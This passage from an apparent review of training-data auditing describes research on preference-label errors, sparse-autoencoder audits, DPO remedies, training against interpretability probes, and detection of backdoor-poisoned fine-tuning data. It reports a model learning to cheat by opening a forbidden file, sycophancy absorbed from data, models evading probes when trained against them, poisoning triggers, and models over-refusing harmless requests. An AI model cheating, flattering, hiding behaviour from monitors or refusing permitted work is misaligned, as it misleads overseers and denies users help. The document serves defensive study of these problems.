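Label noise alone couldn't explain this result, since it would tend to move accuracy towards 25% but not past it. However, many refusals contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", so a simple text search for them might have worked just as well for choosing the pairs. The study reports no comparison with such a search.

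The benchmark also favours refusals. Each safety question has one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score. The starting accuracy of 8.9% therefore shows a strong preference for compliance. The improvement shows that swapping weakened this preference, but not whether the new reward model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The improved accuracy of 46.2% is still low, since every model in Malik and colleagues' list of top performers scored at least 88% on safety.

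Developers use reward models to train chat models, but this experiment didn't include that step, so it doesn't show whether the resulting chat model would be safer. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good chat model, especially if the two models come from different families. The OLMo 2 experiments are stronger evidence in this respect because Xiao and Aranguri retrained the chat model.

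Whether some of the flagged labels are wrong depends on a developer's policy, as in OLMo 2's data. For example, one Arena prompt asks for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. The chosen response is the interview, and the rejected one is a refusal.

Arena's public leaderboard also uses these labels. When Movva and colleagues swapped the 1,000 labels and recalculated the leaderboard, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons.

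### Searching data that has no labels

Supervised fine-tuning data has no preference labels to predict, but it can still contain unintended patterns, such as a phrase that appears whenever the prompt is about maths. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, search for these patterns with a much larger dictionary. They run each text through a "reader" model, Llama-3.3-70B, and apply an SAE that Goodfire had already trained on its activations. For each of about 61,500 named features, they record the highest activation anywhere in the text. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text or the one that will be trained on it.

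To find features that occur together unusually often, they use normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both i and j. Suppose two features each appear in 10% of texts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of texts and the score would be 0. If they appear together in 8%, the score is log 8 / −log 0.08, or about 0.82. The maximum score is 1, which occurs when neither feature ever appears without the other. The researchers ignore pairs of features with similar names, such as "dog" and "pet", because those correlations are obvious.

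In one test, researchers planted ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found these combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

Jiang and colleagues then searched 10,000 records from Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data. Features for maths, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting format) in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the language-model baseline had missed. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. Tulu 3 also used the phrase on new prompts, mostly for problems that had several parts and a named character, and sometimes for coding questions of that kind. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which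 has the same base model, never used it. They did not retrain Tulu 3 without those records, but the phrase is unusual enough that the training data is very probably its source.

The researchers also compared their method with ordinary text embeddings, which they call dense because the individual numbers have no names. Dense embeddings grouped solutions to school maths problems by subject, such as money or time. The SAE version, using only the features related to reasoning, grouped them by how they were written. In a search for "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE version returned a text that actually repeated itself. This is useful for an audit because many spurious patterns concern style rather than subject. In comparisons between two datasets, the SAE method found larger differences than language-model methods, which cost two to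 eight times as much. Dense embeddings take less compute than either.

This search can find only what the SAE's dictionary contains. About 4,000 of the SAE's 65,536 features had no available description, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features, which could be the ones a safety audit most needs. *From Weights to Words* (2026) offers a way to look for preferences that an SAE misses. A language model writes reasons for choosing each response in a pair, then condenses them into a small set of named scales, each with a description of its low and high ends. This depends on the model generating the right reasons, so it could miss a pattern as odd as "I hope it is correct".

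## Predicting and changing what preference training teaches

Movva et al. and Jiang et al. examined data with a separate embedding model or reader model. Bhalla et al., at Goodfire, instead used the features of the model they were about to train. They forecast which features DPO would make more or less common, ran DPO, and compared the results with the forecast. They then tried to prevent the changes they did not want.

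Most of the work used Dolci, the dataset of 259,922 preference pairs that Olmo 3 was trained on. Ai2 publishes the pairs, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes, so the researchers could change one stage of training while keeping the others the same.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses by feature

Bhalla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised data. They then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on that model's activations. The forecast takes five steps:

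1. Group the features. Two features belong together if they tend to be active on the same texts. This gave 814 groups, including one for Jewish and Christian scripture and worship.
2. Group the preference pairs by topic. For each pair, add up how often each feature group is active in the two responses together, then cluster the pairs with similar totals. This gave 512 data clusters with a median of 401 pairs.
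3. For each pair and feature group, count the features active only in the chosen response, subtract the number active only in the rejected response, and divide by the size of the group. The result is the pair's lean, u. A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens.
4. Compare the average lean inside a data cluster with the average outside it: Δ = ū(inside) − ū(outside).
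5. Recalculate Δ separately on the odd and even rows of the dataset. Keep the result only if both halves have the same sign, and rank it by the smaller of the two values.

Suppose a group of ten features concerns refusals. In one pair, six of them are active only in the rejected response, one only in the chosen response, and three in both or neither. The lean is (1 − 6) / 10 = −0.5. If the lean averages −0.30 in a cluster of requests for illicit fiction and 0.05 elsewhere, Δ is −0.35, which means the labels in that cluster favour responses that refuse less than usual.

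In step 2, the researchers deliberately ignore which response the annotators preferred. If they had clustered the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, they would have found differences in every cluster because of how they built it. Comparing with the rest of the dataset in step 4 removes general tendencies. For example, chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which gives most features more chances to fire.

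The split-half check is weak by itself because there are more than 400,000 combinations of data cluster and feature group, and a combination with no real effect would pass about half the time. Ranking by the smaller value does more to push noise down the list. Goodfire has put the results in a public explorer, which also gives each difference a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error). According to the explorer's notes, these scores are inflated and useful only for ranking.

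### Starting from the prompt

Whether a response feature is a problem depends on the context. If refusals are more common among chosen responses, a model trained on the data may learn to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, or it may learn to refuse ordinary medical questions. To separate these cases, Bhalla and colleagues built a second view that starts from the type of prompt.

They grouped SAE features that are active on the same prompts, and separately grouped response features whose activity differs in similar ways between chosen and rejected responses. For each prompt group, they took the examples that matched it most strongly and calculated how far the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones along each response group. Δ is again the average for these examples minus the average for the rest. A high Δ supports a forecast such as "when someone asks a speculative physics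 question, training will reward praise for the question".

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO and measured how much each feature group had changed. The R² between the forecast and measured changes was 0.9 for forecasts by response feature and 0.58 for forecasts by prompt type.

Many of the prompt types each cover only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a cluster this small may be too rare to change the model noticeably. Averages over so few examples are also noisier, which would lower R² even if the method worked equally well for them. Response features such as formatting or stock refusal phrases appear throughout the dataset, so they have neither problem.

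The R² of 0.9 needs careful interpretation because the same SAE produced both the forecast and the measured change, and the test prompts came from the training data. It is good evidence that DPO amplifies the differences the SAE detects, at least on familiar prompts. It doesn't show that a person would notice the change or that the change would extend to other prompts, so the researchers tested several of the predicted behaviours separately.

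### What they found in Dolci

The view by response feature pointed to pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests. Many disguise the request as fiction. In one of Goodfire's examples, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI that finds a drug dealer in the lawless world of "Cyberia". The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. Before DPO, Llama refused to help a supposed thriller writer describe how a character made a handgun fully automatic. After DPO, it was more willing to help.

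The view by prompt type found four narrower behaviours:

- Invented links. When someone asks for resources on a sensitive topic, such as stigma against unemployed people, the chosen response includes specific web links and the rejected one names organisations without them. The trained model learned to produce links, but almost all of those the researchers inspected were made up.
- Flattery about physics. A confused question about the double-slit experiment gets a chosen response that opens with praise for how deeply the user is thinking. The rejected response goes straight to the explanation.
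- Benchmark recognition. Some prompts describe several research datasets and ask which one suits a project. The rejected response is just a name, such as "COCO", while the chosen one explains what the dataset contains and how researchers use it.
- Fan fiction about flatulence and dead fish. The chosen responses write the scene and the rejected ones decline in a single sentence.

Bhalla and colleagues print two fan-fiction prompts, and both end with a formatting instruction. One calls for placeholders in square brackets and the other for a title in double angle brackets. As in OLMo 2's data, the compliant answers may have earned credit for following the format.

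Benchmark recognition is less clearly a fault. The researchers worry that this knowledge could make later evaluations of the model unreliable. But recommending a suitable dataset is a legitimate task, and recognising a benchmark from its description is different from noticing that a particular question is part of a test.

### Four ways to stop the reward from crediting a concept

Bhalla and colleagues explain their remedies with a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point π₀. The ideal trained model is

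π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

They treat the reward as a sum of contributions from different concepts. Suppose two answers are equally probable before training and β is 0.5. One answer's reward is higher by 1.0, of which 0.6 is for clarity and 0.4 is for containing links. Training makes that answer e^(1.0/0.5), or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. If the links earned no credit, the model would still learn to be clearer, but the ratio would be e^(0.6/0.5), or about 3.3.

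There are several places to remove that credit:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or only the tokens, in which the concept appears to account for the preference. Researchers have also filtered pretraining data token by token.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "Use emoji liberally throughout your response". The model can then attribute the emoji to the instruction instead of learning to use them everywhere. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.
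- Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training. This makes responses with the trait more probable already, so the parameters have less reason to change. Developers switch the steering off afterwards.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.

For DPO, reward shaping adds one term to the loss. If m is the usual DPO margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and s₊ and s₋ are their scores for the concept, then

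loss = −log σ( m + λ(s₊ − s₋) )

At the start of training m is zero, and the weight of a pair in the update is σ(−λ(s₊ − s₋)). If λ = 2 and the concept is unwanted, a pair whose chosen response scores one point higher has its weight cut from 0.5 to 0.12. If the rejected response scores one point higher, the weight rises to 0.88. With fixed scores, reward shaping is therefore a soft form of filtering that can also strengthen useful pairs. A negative λ encourages the concept instead.

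All of this assumes that the contributions are independent. If clear answers also tend to contain links, removing the credit for links will remove some of the credit for clarity.

### Planted traits and side effects

To test the remedies on a known fault, the researchers planted five traits one at a time: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to show it. For about 5% of the preference prompts, they also generated a new pair in which only the chosen response showed the trait. In the goblin test, the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions.

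All four remedies reduced the traits, although token filtering did less for diffuse ones such as overconfidence. Removing whole examples would have been too easy, since it could have just removed the planted pairs. The test was also favourable because the researchers already knew the trait, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted pairs and the examples used to build the trait's direction. On separate test examples, these directions distinguished trait from non-trait responses almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 or higher, but real faults are rarely so easy to distinguish.

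Ordinary formatting was a harder test. DPO on Dolci makes Llama use more bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes, which a program can count. The researchers tried to reduce one of these at a time. Token filtering and reward shaping brought the rates closest to their levels before DPO, generally with little loss of accuracy, but the results varied a lot depending on which tool supplied the scores.

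Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others as well. For instance, a linear probe trained to find bold text partly responded to decorated text in general. SAE features were more specific but removed less of the target, probably because each one covers only a narrow part of a concept such as style. A single feature may cover bold text in one context and miss it in another. Reducing several kinds of formatting at once may suit a developer who wants plainer answers, but one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables would need to check both.

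### Refusals in models of up to 70 billion parameters

The researchers then used filtering and reward shaping to counter the loss of refusals. They built a refusal direction from the SFT model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and scored each response by its highest projection onto this direction at any token. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored highest relative to the chosen one. Reward shaping used the same scores to favour refusals. They trained three of the models on Dolci and the 70B model on the Tulu 3 preference data.

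| Model | Version | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| | DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| | DPO, filtered | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
| | DPO, reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Before DPO | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| | DPO | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| | DPO, filtered | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
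| | DPO, reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Before DPO | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| | DPO | 14.3% | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| | DPO, filtered | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| | DPO, reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Before DPO | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
| | DPO | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| | DPO, filtered | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| | DPO, reward shaping | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

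Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which gave the lowest rate of harmful responses on every model. But it also made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than they did before DPO. Filtering looks like the better compromise for many developers. It reduced the rate of harmful responses to the pre-DPO level or lower, while the models still answered at least 93% of harmless requests and kept nearly all of their accuracy gains.

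For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, which may overstate the results. The researchers tried only one setting each for filtering and reward shaping on the two larger models, so choosing the best setting can't explain the improvement there. They don't report a run that removed a random 5% of pairs, but random removal seems unlikely to cut harmful responses by three-quarters, as filtering did on the 70B model.

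Activation steering did worse than filtering on every model except Llama 8B. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from these experiments.

### Behaviours that the remedies barely changed

The narrow behaviours were much harder to remove. The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each behaviour and retrained Llama 8B with different remedies. The table shows the best result for each type of remedy, and lower numbers are better.

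| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark recognition | Share of benchmarks named | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.28 (filtering), 0.23 (reward shaping) |
| Odd fan fiction | Average of seven content scores | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (filtering) |
| Invented links | Links that did not work | 37 | 412 | 354 (filtering), 399 (reward shaping) |
| Physics flattery | Praise, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) |

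Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it reversed just 15% of the increase that DPO had caused. This reduction came from dropping 9,732 pairs with web addresses in the chosen response, which were found by a text search without using the model's internals. Reward shaping with a learned direction had almost no effect on the links. If the search caught most of the addresses, much of the increase must have come from other pairs, perhaps through a general preference for detailed answers that look authoritative.

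The model still wrote the fan fiction after two kinds of filtering. One removed the whole prompt cluster, about 0.3% of the pairs, and left the score slightly higher, at 3.91. The other removed every pair with words for flatulence, about 0.1% of the data. The researchers then adapted their search to the SFT data, which has no rejected responses, and found a substantially larger cluster of the same stories. The model had therefore learned to write them before DPO began. Other preference pairs that reward fan fiction in general could then have strengthened this kind.

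That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by repeating SFT without the stories. It does suggest that developers should audit both stages of training, because a clean preference dataset can still amplify something the model learned earlier.

Bhalla and colleagues blame most of these failures on the assumption of independence. Flattery in answers about physics combines a topic with a manner of answering, and neither is a fault alone. The researchers had more success when a concept was well represented in the data. For example, reward shaping could make a model steadily more playful, and could make it more poetic for creative writing requests but not for other requests.

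### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

A later study from Goodfire describes a behaviour that may be out of reach for any audit of individual pairs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, examined how Olmo 3 responds when a user wrongly objects to its answers. They asked factual multiple-choice questions, told the model that it was mistaken, and counted how often it changed its answer. DPO on Dolci made this considerably more common. (Bhalla and colleagues had found little overall change in sycophancy, but in Llama and with different tests.)

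An LLM judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs, and more often in the rejected responses than the chosen ones. Removing 30,000 pairs selected using a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly. The tokens with the highest projections onto that direction looked much like those for a random direction, and were mostly related to formatting and the ends of sentences.

The likely cause is how Ai2 built the dataset. In most of the pairs, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The strong model is over ten times as sycophantic as the weak one on this test. By learning to prefer the strong model's responses, Olmo 3 may have absorbed its other tendencies, including ones that no single response shows. This resembles subliminal learning. Choosing a less sycophantic model to write the responses might help,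 as dropping certain source models did with OLMo 2, but Fel and colleagues did not try it.

Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting all reduced sycophancy only to the extent that they reduced learning in general, as a lower learning rate would. What worked was a penalty on how much the sycophancy direction affects the model's preference for the chosen response. For an activation z, a direction v and a preference margin s, the penalty is

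( (∇s · v) (z · v) )²

The first factor measures how much the margin would change if the activation moved one unit along the direction. The second is the activation's projection onto the direction. If the margin would rise by 0.5 and the projection is 2, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The penalty falls to zero if the model stops using sycophancy to rank the responses, even if its activations still represent sycophancy. On models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty largely prevented the increase in sycophancy and kept most of what DPO had taught.

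### Whether training on internal readings spoils them

Some people in AI safety strongly oppose this penalty because it changes the model through the same activations that researchers use to inspect it. They call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". If training penalises whatever a probe detects, a model can lower the penalty by behaving better, or by representing the same bad behaviour in a way that the probe misses. In the second case, developers would lose the tool they need to detect the remaining problem. Some critics add that splitting the training signal into named concepts doesn't help unless people understand all of them, because the training pressure will shift to the concepts they don't understand.

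The refusal experiments provide some evidence on both sides. Bhalla and colleagues took the refusal direction from before DPO and tested whether it could still steer the trained models. After filtering or reward shaping, it worked about as well as before. After one form of activation steering, it was less effective. A new direction calculated from the trained model was also less effective, so the model had not simply moved refusal to another direction.

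That form of steering pushed the model away from refusing while it trained on the chosen responses, so that it would have to learn to refuse more strongly. But many of those responses comply with harmful requests, and the model may have learned to counteract the steering. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better, which accounts for the refusals there instead of working against the data. In the 70B model, harmful responses fell to 8.8% with this method, compared with 17.9% with the first.

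Fel and colleagues studied detection more directly. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B solved number puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, and the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. In a second experiment, they trained two chat models to give fewer harmful answers.

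The important difference was whether gradients passed through the probe's score. When they do, training can lower the score by directly changing the activations the probe reads. Otherwise, the score only affects which responses training favours. The table shows how well the original probe worked after training, where 0.5 is chance.

| Experiment | Before training | Gradients through the score | No gradients through the score | New probe fitted afterwards |
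|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on puzzles (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

The critics are right that training can ruin a probe, sometimes quickly. By the end of one longer run, the original probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones. But the information was still in the activations and could still be read with a new linear probe.

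Two other studies support that last point. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) passed gradients through the probe's score on purpose. With a fixed probe, training moved the models' activations to the safe side, but the models still gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probe, the answers improved, sometimes in odd ways. One model, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the original probe still worked after preference training but not after supervised fine-tuning, and that retrained probes regained high accuracy in both cases.

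However, fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to get for toxicity or opening a forbidden file, but much harder for a kind of deception nobody has noticed. Fel and colleagues also caution that larger models might hide a concept in ways not seen in their experiments. Even an intact probe doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In their longest runs without gradients through the score, the models drifted into moralising passages and repeated refusals, which the probe rated as harmless.

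Most data audits carry less of this risk. For the refusal experiments, Bhalla and colleagues calculated every score once, from a frozen copy of the SFT model, before DPO began. No gradient passed through the scores, so training did not reward the model for changing how it represented refusals. Filtering has a related weakness, however, because it removes only the examples that a direction detects. A low score on the filtered dataset is therefore poor evidence that the dataset is clean. Checking that requires a method that was not used for filtering, such as testing the retrained model's behaviour.

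## Detecting poisoned, mislabelled and leaked examples by their position among the others

The methods so far describe what a record would teach a model, using a direction, a change in behaviour or a list of named features. An auditor can instead look at where a record's activation lies relative to those of other records. Planted examples may form a small group apart from the rest, and a mislabelled example may lie among records with the opposite label. The auditor does not need to name a trait in advance, but this approach works only if faulty records lie in different places from sound ones.

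### Activation clustering

The approach began with image and text classifiers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned classifier gives planted and ordinary examples the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. In one test, they added a made-up signature to the end of positive film reviews and labelled those reviews negative. After training, the classifier called positive reviews negative if they carried the signature, whereas it called ordinary reviews negative because of their complaints.

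The method has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activation for every training example, and sort the activations by label.
3. Compress the activations for each label to a small number of dimensions, because distances become less informative in very high dimensions.
4. Split each label's activations into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that places two centres and assigns every point to the nearer one.
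5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, k-means put planted and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. The difficulty is deciding whether either cluster is poisoned, because k-means returns two clusters even when nothing is wrong. They suggest three checks. The first is cluster size, since clean data tended to split about evenly while planted examples formed a smaller cluster. The second is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other. The third, which takes the most computation, is to retrain without the suspect cluster and have the new classifier label it. If the classifier assigns more of the cluster's examples to some other class than to their given label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

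Later tests on images found that these checks can fail. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), on medical images, flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of its class. Without that limit, the method reports a false minority cluster in every clean class, and even with it some false alarms remain. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images had higher silhouette scores than sets that contained backdoor examples. The checks can also miss subtle triggers, such as one described in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) that alters a single pixel and leaves poisoned and clean images too close together to separate.

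### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For all the examples with one label, they subtract the average activation ā from each activation aᵢ. They then find the top singular vector v of the results, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. The score is the squared projection onto that direction:

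score(i) = [(aᵢ − ā) · v]²

Suppose that, after subtracting the average, four clean examples have the activations (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a planted one has (4, 0). The squared first entries sum to 20 and the squared second entries to 4, so the direction of greatest variation is v = (1, 0). Squaring each activation's component along v gives a score of 1 for each clean example and 16 for the planted one.

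This resembles the raw projection onto a trait direction, except that the direction comes from the data, so nobody has to specify it. Because the projection is squared, an example can score highly at either end of the direction.

The auditor sets an upper limit ε on the share of poisoned examples, removes the top-scoring 1.5ε of the data and retrains from scratch. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. As few as 250 planted images made a model misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data. The procedure failed on raw pixels because the trigger accounted for too little of the variation. Training apparently amplified the trigger inside the network because the trigger predicted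 the label so well.

The score needs a wide enough gap between the two groups. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates them reliably if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the two μ are the groups' average activations, σ² is an upper bound on the variance within either group along any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be at least √(6/0.05), or about 11, times σ apart. The method may still work with a smaller gap, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary. The formula is more useful for showing how the problem gets harder as poisoned examples become rarer.

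Both methods also work on one label at a time, and chat data has no such labels. A single top singular vector computed for a whole instruction dataset may mainly reflect language, subject or answer length. The highest scores would then go to unusual but harmless records.

### Why rare examples matter

Souly and colleagues showed that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In their fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

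A larger dataset therefore makes the poison harder to find without making the model safer. In Tran and colleagues' formula, the gap sufficient for detection is 11σ with 250 poisoned examples in 5,000, 49σ with 250 in 100,000, and 155σ with 250 in a million.

The number of false alarms also grows with the dataset. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean records, a dataset of 100,000 produces about 1,000 false alarms, four times the number of poisoned examples in this case. An auditor could still remove everything flagged, since losing 1% of the data would rarely matter. But to find out who planted the examples or what they train a model to do, the auditor would have to check the flagged records one by one.

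### Tests on fine-tuning data for language models

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three filters on four question-answering datasets, using Llama-2-7B. They poisoned 10% of the records with four kinds of trigger: inserted tokens, an inserted sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. CUBE, an earlier method, clusters records by their activations, and GraCeFul clusters them by their gradients. GradSentry, their own method, also uses gradients but scores each record separately, by how evenly its gradient spreads over directions.

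The study reports recall (the share of poisoned records found) and F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged records that are poisoned. With 10% of the records poisoned, these figures imply the false-alarm rates below. Each range covers the four triggers.

| Dataset | CUBE: found | CUBE: clean records flagged | GraCeFul: found | GraCeFul: clean records flagged | GradSentry: found | GradSentry: clean records flagged |
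|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 20–23% | 89–90% | 0% | 100% | 8–10% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 34–38% | 100% | 0% | 100% | under 0.1% |
| CoQA | 98–100% | 22–48% | 99–100% | 0% | 100% | under 0.1% |
| NQ | 100% | 9–42% | 98–100% | 0% | 100% | 0.5–0.6% |

Clustering activations found nearly all the poisoned records but also discarded between a tenth and a half of the clean ones. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 50% to 99.5% of the test prompts containing the trigger. After filtering with CUBE and retraining, it never succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary questions was about 1.8 percentage points lower on average than without a filter, a loss that may be acceptable to a developer with plenty of data. But in a dataset of 100,000 records with 250 poisoned ones, CUBE would flag about 9,000 clean records even at its lowest false-alarm rate.

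GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned records in WebQA, yet the attack failed after retraining. A filter can therefore work without finding every poisoned record, if too few remain for the model to learn the behaviour.

Every poisoned answer in this comparison ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link, so a search for repeated phrases would probably have found them too. A backdoor whose examples share no wording could be much harder to detect, both in the text and in the activations.

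Zhao and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%. At 5% or less, both clustering methods did substantially worse than GradSentry, which had an average F1 of 82%, probably because a few scattered records don't form a stable cluster. When more than half of the data was poisoned, the F1 of both clustering methods fell to 50% or less, because the smaller group was now the clean one. Neither method could run on the smallest dataset. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also describes CUBE's results as mixed. Attackers have little need to poison a large share of the data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), poisoning 1% of the training data made every tested attack on a code model succeed 100% of the time.

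Detecting that a dataset has been poisoned is easier than finding the poisoned records. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the same unlabelled prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder to remove changes in style. With 1% of the fine-tuning data contaminated, this method distinguished contaminated models from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000 across four architectures, with no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. Tests of the models' written output detected nothing until contamination exceeded 7.5%. As with OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, the warning comes only after training and doesn't identify the records responsible.

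### Poison that does not stand apart

Clustering and spectral scores both depend on poisoned records sharing something that sets them apart from the rest. This could fail for the goblin trait that Goodfire planted, because the responses that mention goblins cover many subjects and may lie closer to other records on those subjects than to each other. The benchmark-recognition pairs in Dolci, by contrast, are similar enough to form a group, but so are any dataset's recipes or chess questions, and an auditor can't tell from position alone which group is a problem.

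Some planted examples look like ordinary data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) applied activation clustering and spectral signatures to embeddings from a separate text model, and found that neither method stopped such examples from teaching a planted trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of poisoned data can depend on the clean data around it, which limits any audit that judges a set of records in isolation.

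### Wrong labels and nearest neighbours

An auditor can look for wrong labels by comparing each record with the ones most like it. If similar texts should have the same label, a record whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours may be mislabelled.

Suppose a conversation carries the label "safe", and the labels of its five nearest neighbours are unsafe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe. The neighbours' votes form the vector (0.2, 0.8), with the share for "safe" first. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, score the label by the cosine similarity between this vector and (1, 0), which stands for "safe":

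score = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.24

The label "unsafe" would have scored 0.97. The auditor ranks all the records labelled "safe" by this score and flags those at the bottom.

To decide how many examples to flag, Zhu and colleagues estimate the error rate without knowing any true labels. If neighbouring records belong to the same class, any disagreement between their labels comes from labelling errors. In the simplest case, each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two neighbours then disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of neighbouring pairs disagree, e is 10%. The full method also compares labels in groups of three, so it can estimate a different error rate for each class.

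The method finds the neighbours using a separate sentence-embedding model, but an auditor could apply the same calculation to the activations of the model to be trained.

### Label errors in safety datasets

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 11 safety datasets. Seven came from Jigsaw's Civil Comments, about two million online comments rated for toxicity, threats and other properties. The other four contained conversations with chatbots. The method flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels, and the rate ranged from 2.2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness data.

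The harmlessness figure has a different explanation from the others. The original data consists of pairs of conversations, with a record of which is less harmful. The researchers split every pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, although both may be harmful. They acknowledge that this caused much of the noise. They estimate that the resulting labels contained essentially no information about harm before cleaning, even though the original comparisons may have been correct.

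To check the flags, human annotators relabelled 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones from the toxicity data. They judged 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the unflagged ones to be wrong, so a flagged label was more than twice as likely to be wrong. But they agreed with the other 585 flagged labels, so by their judgment, automatically changing every flagged label would have introduced more errors than it removed.

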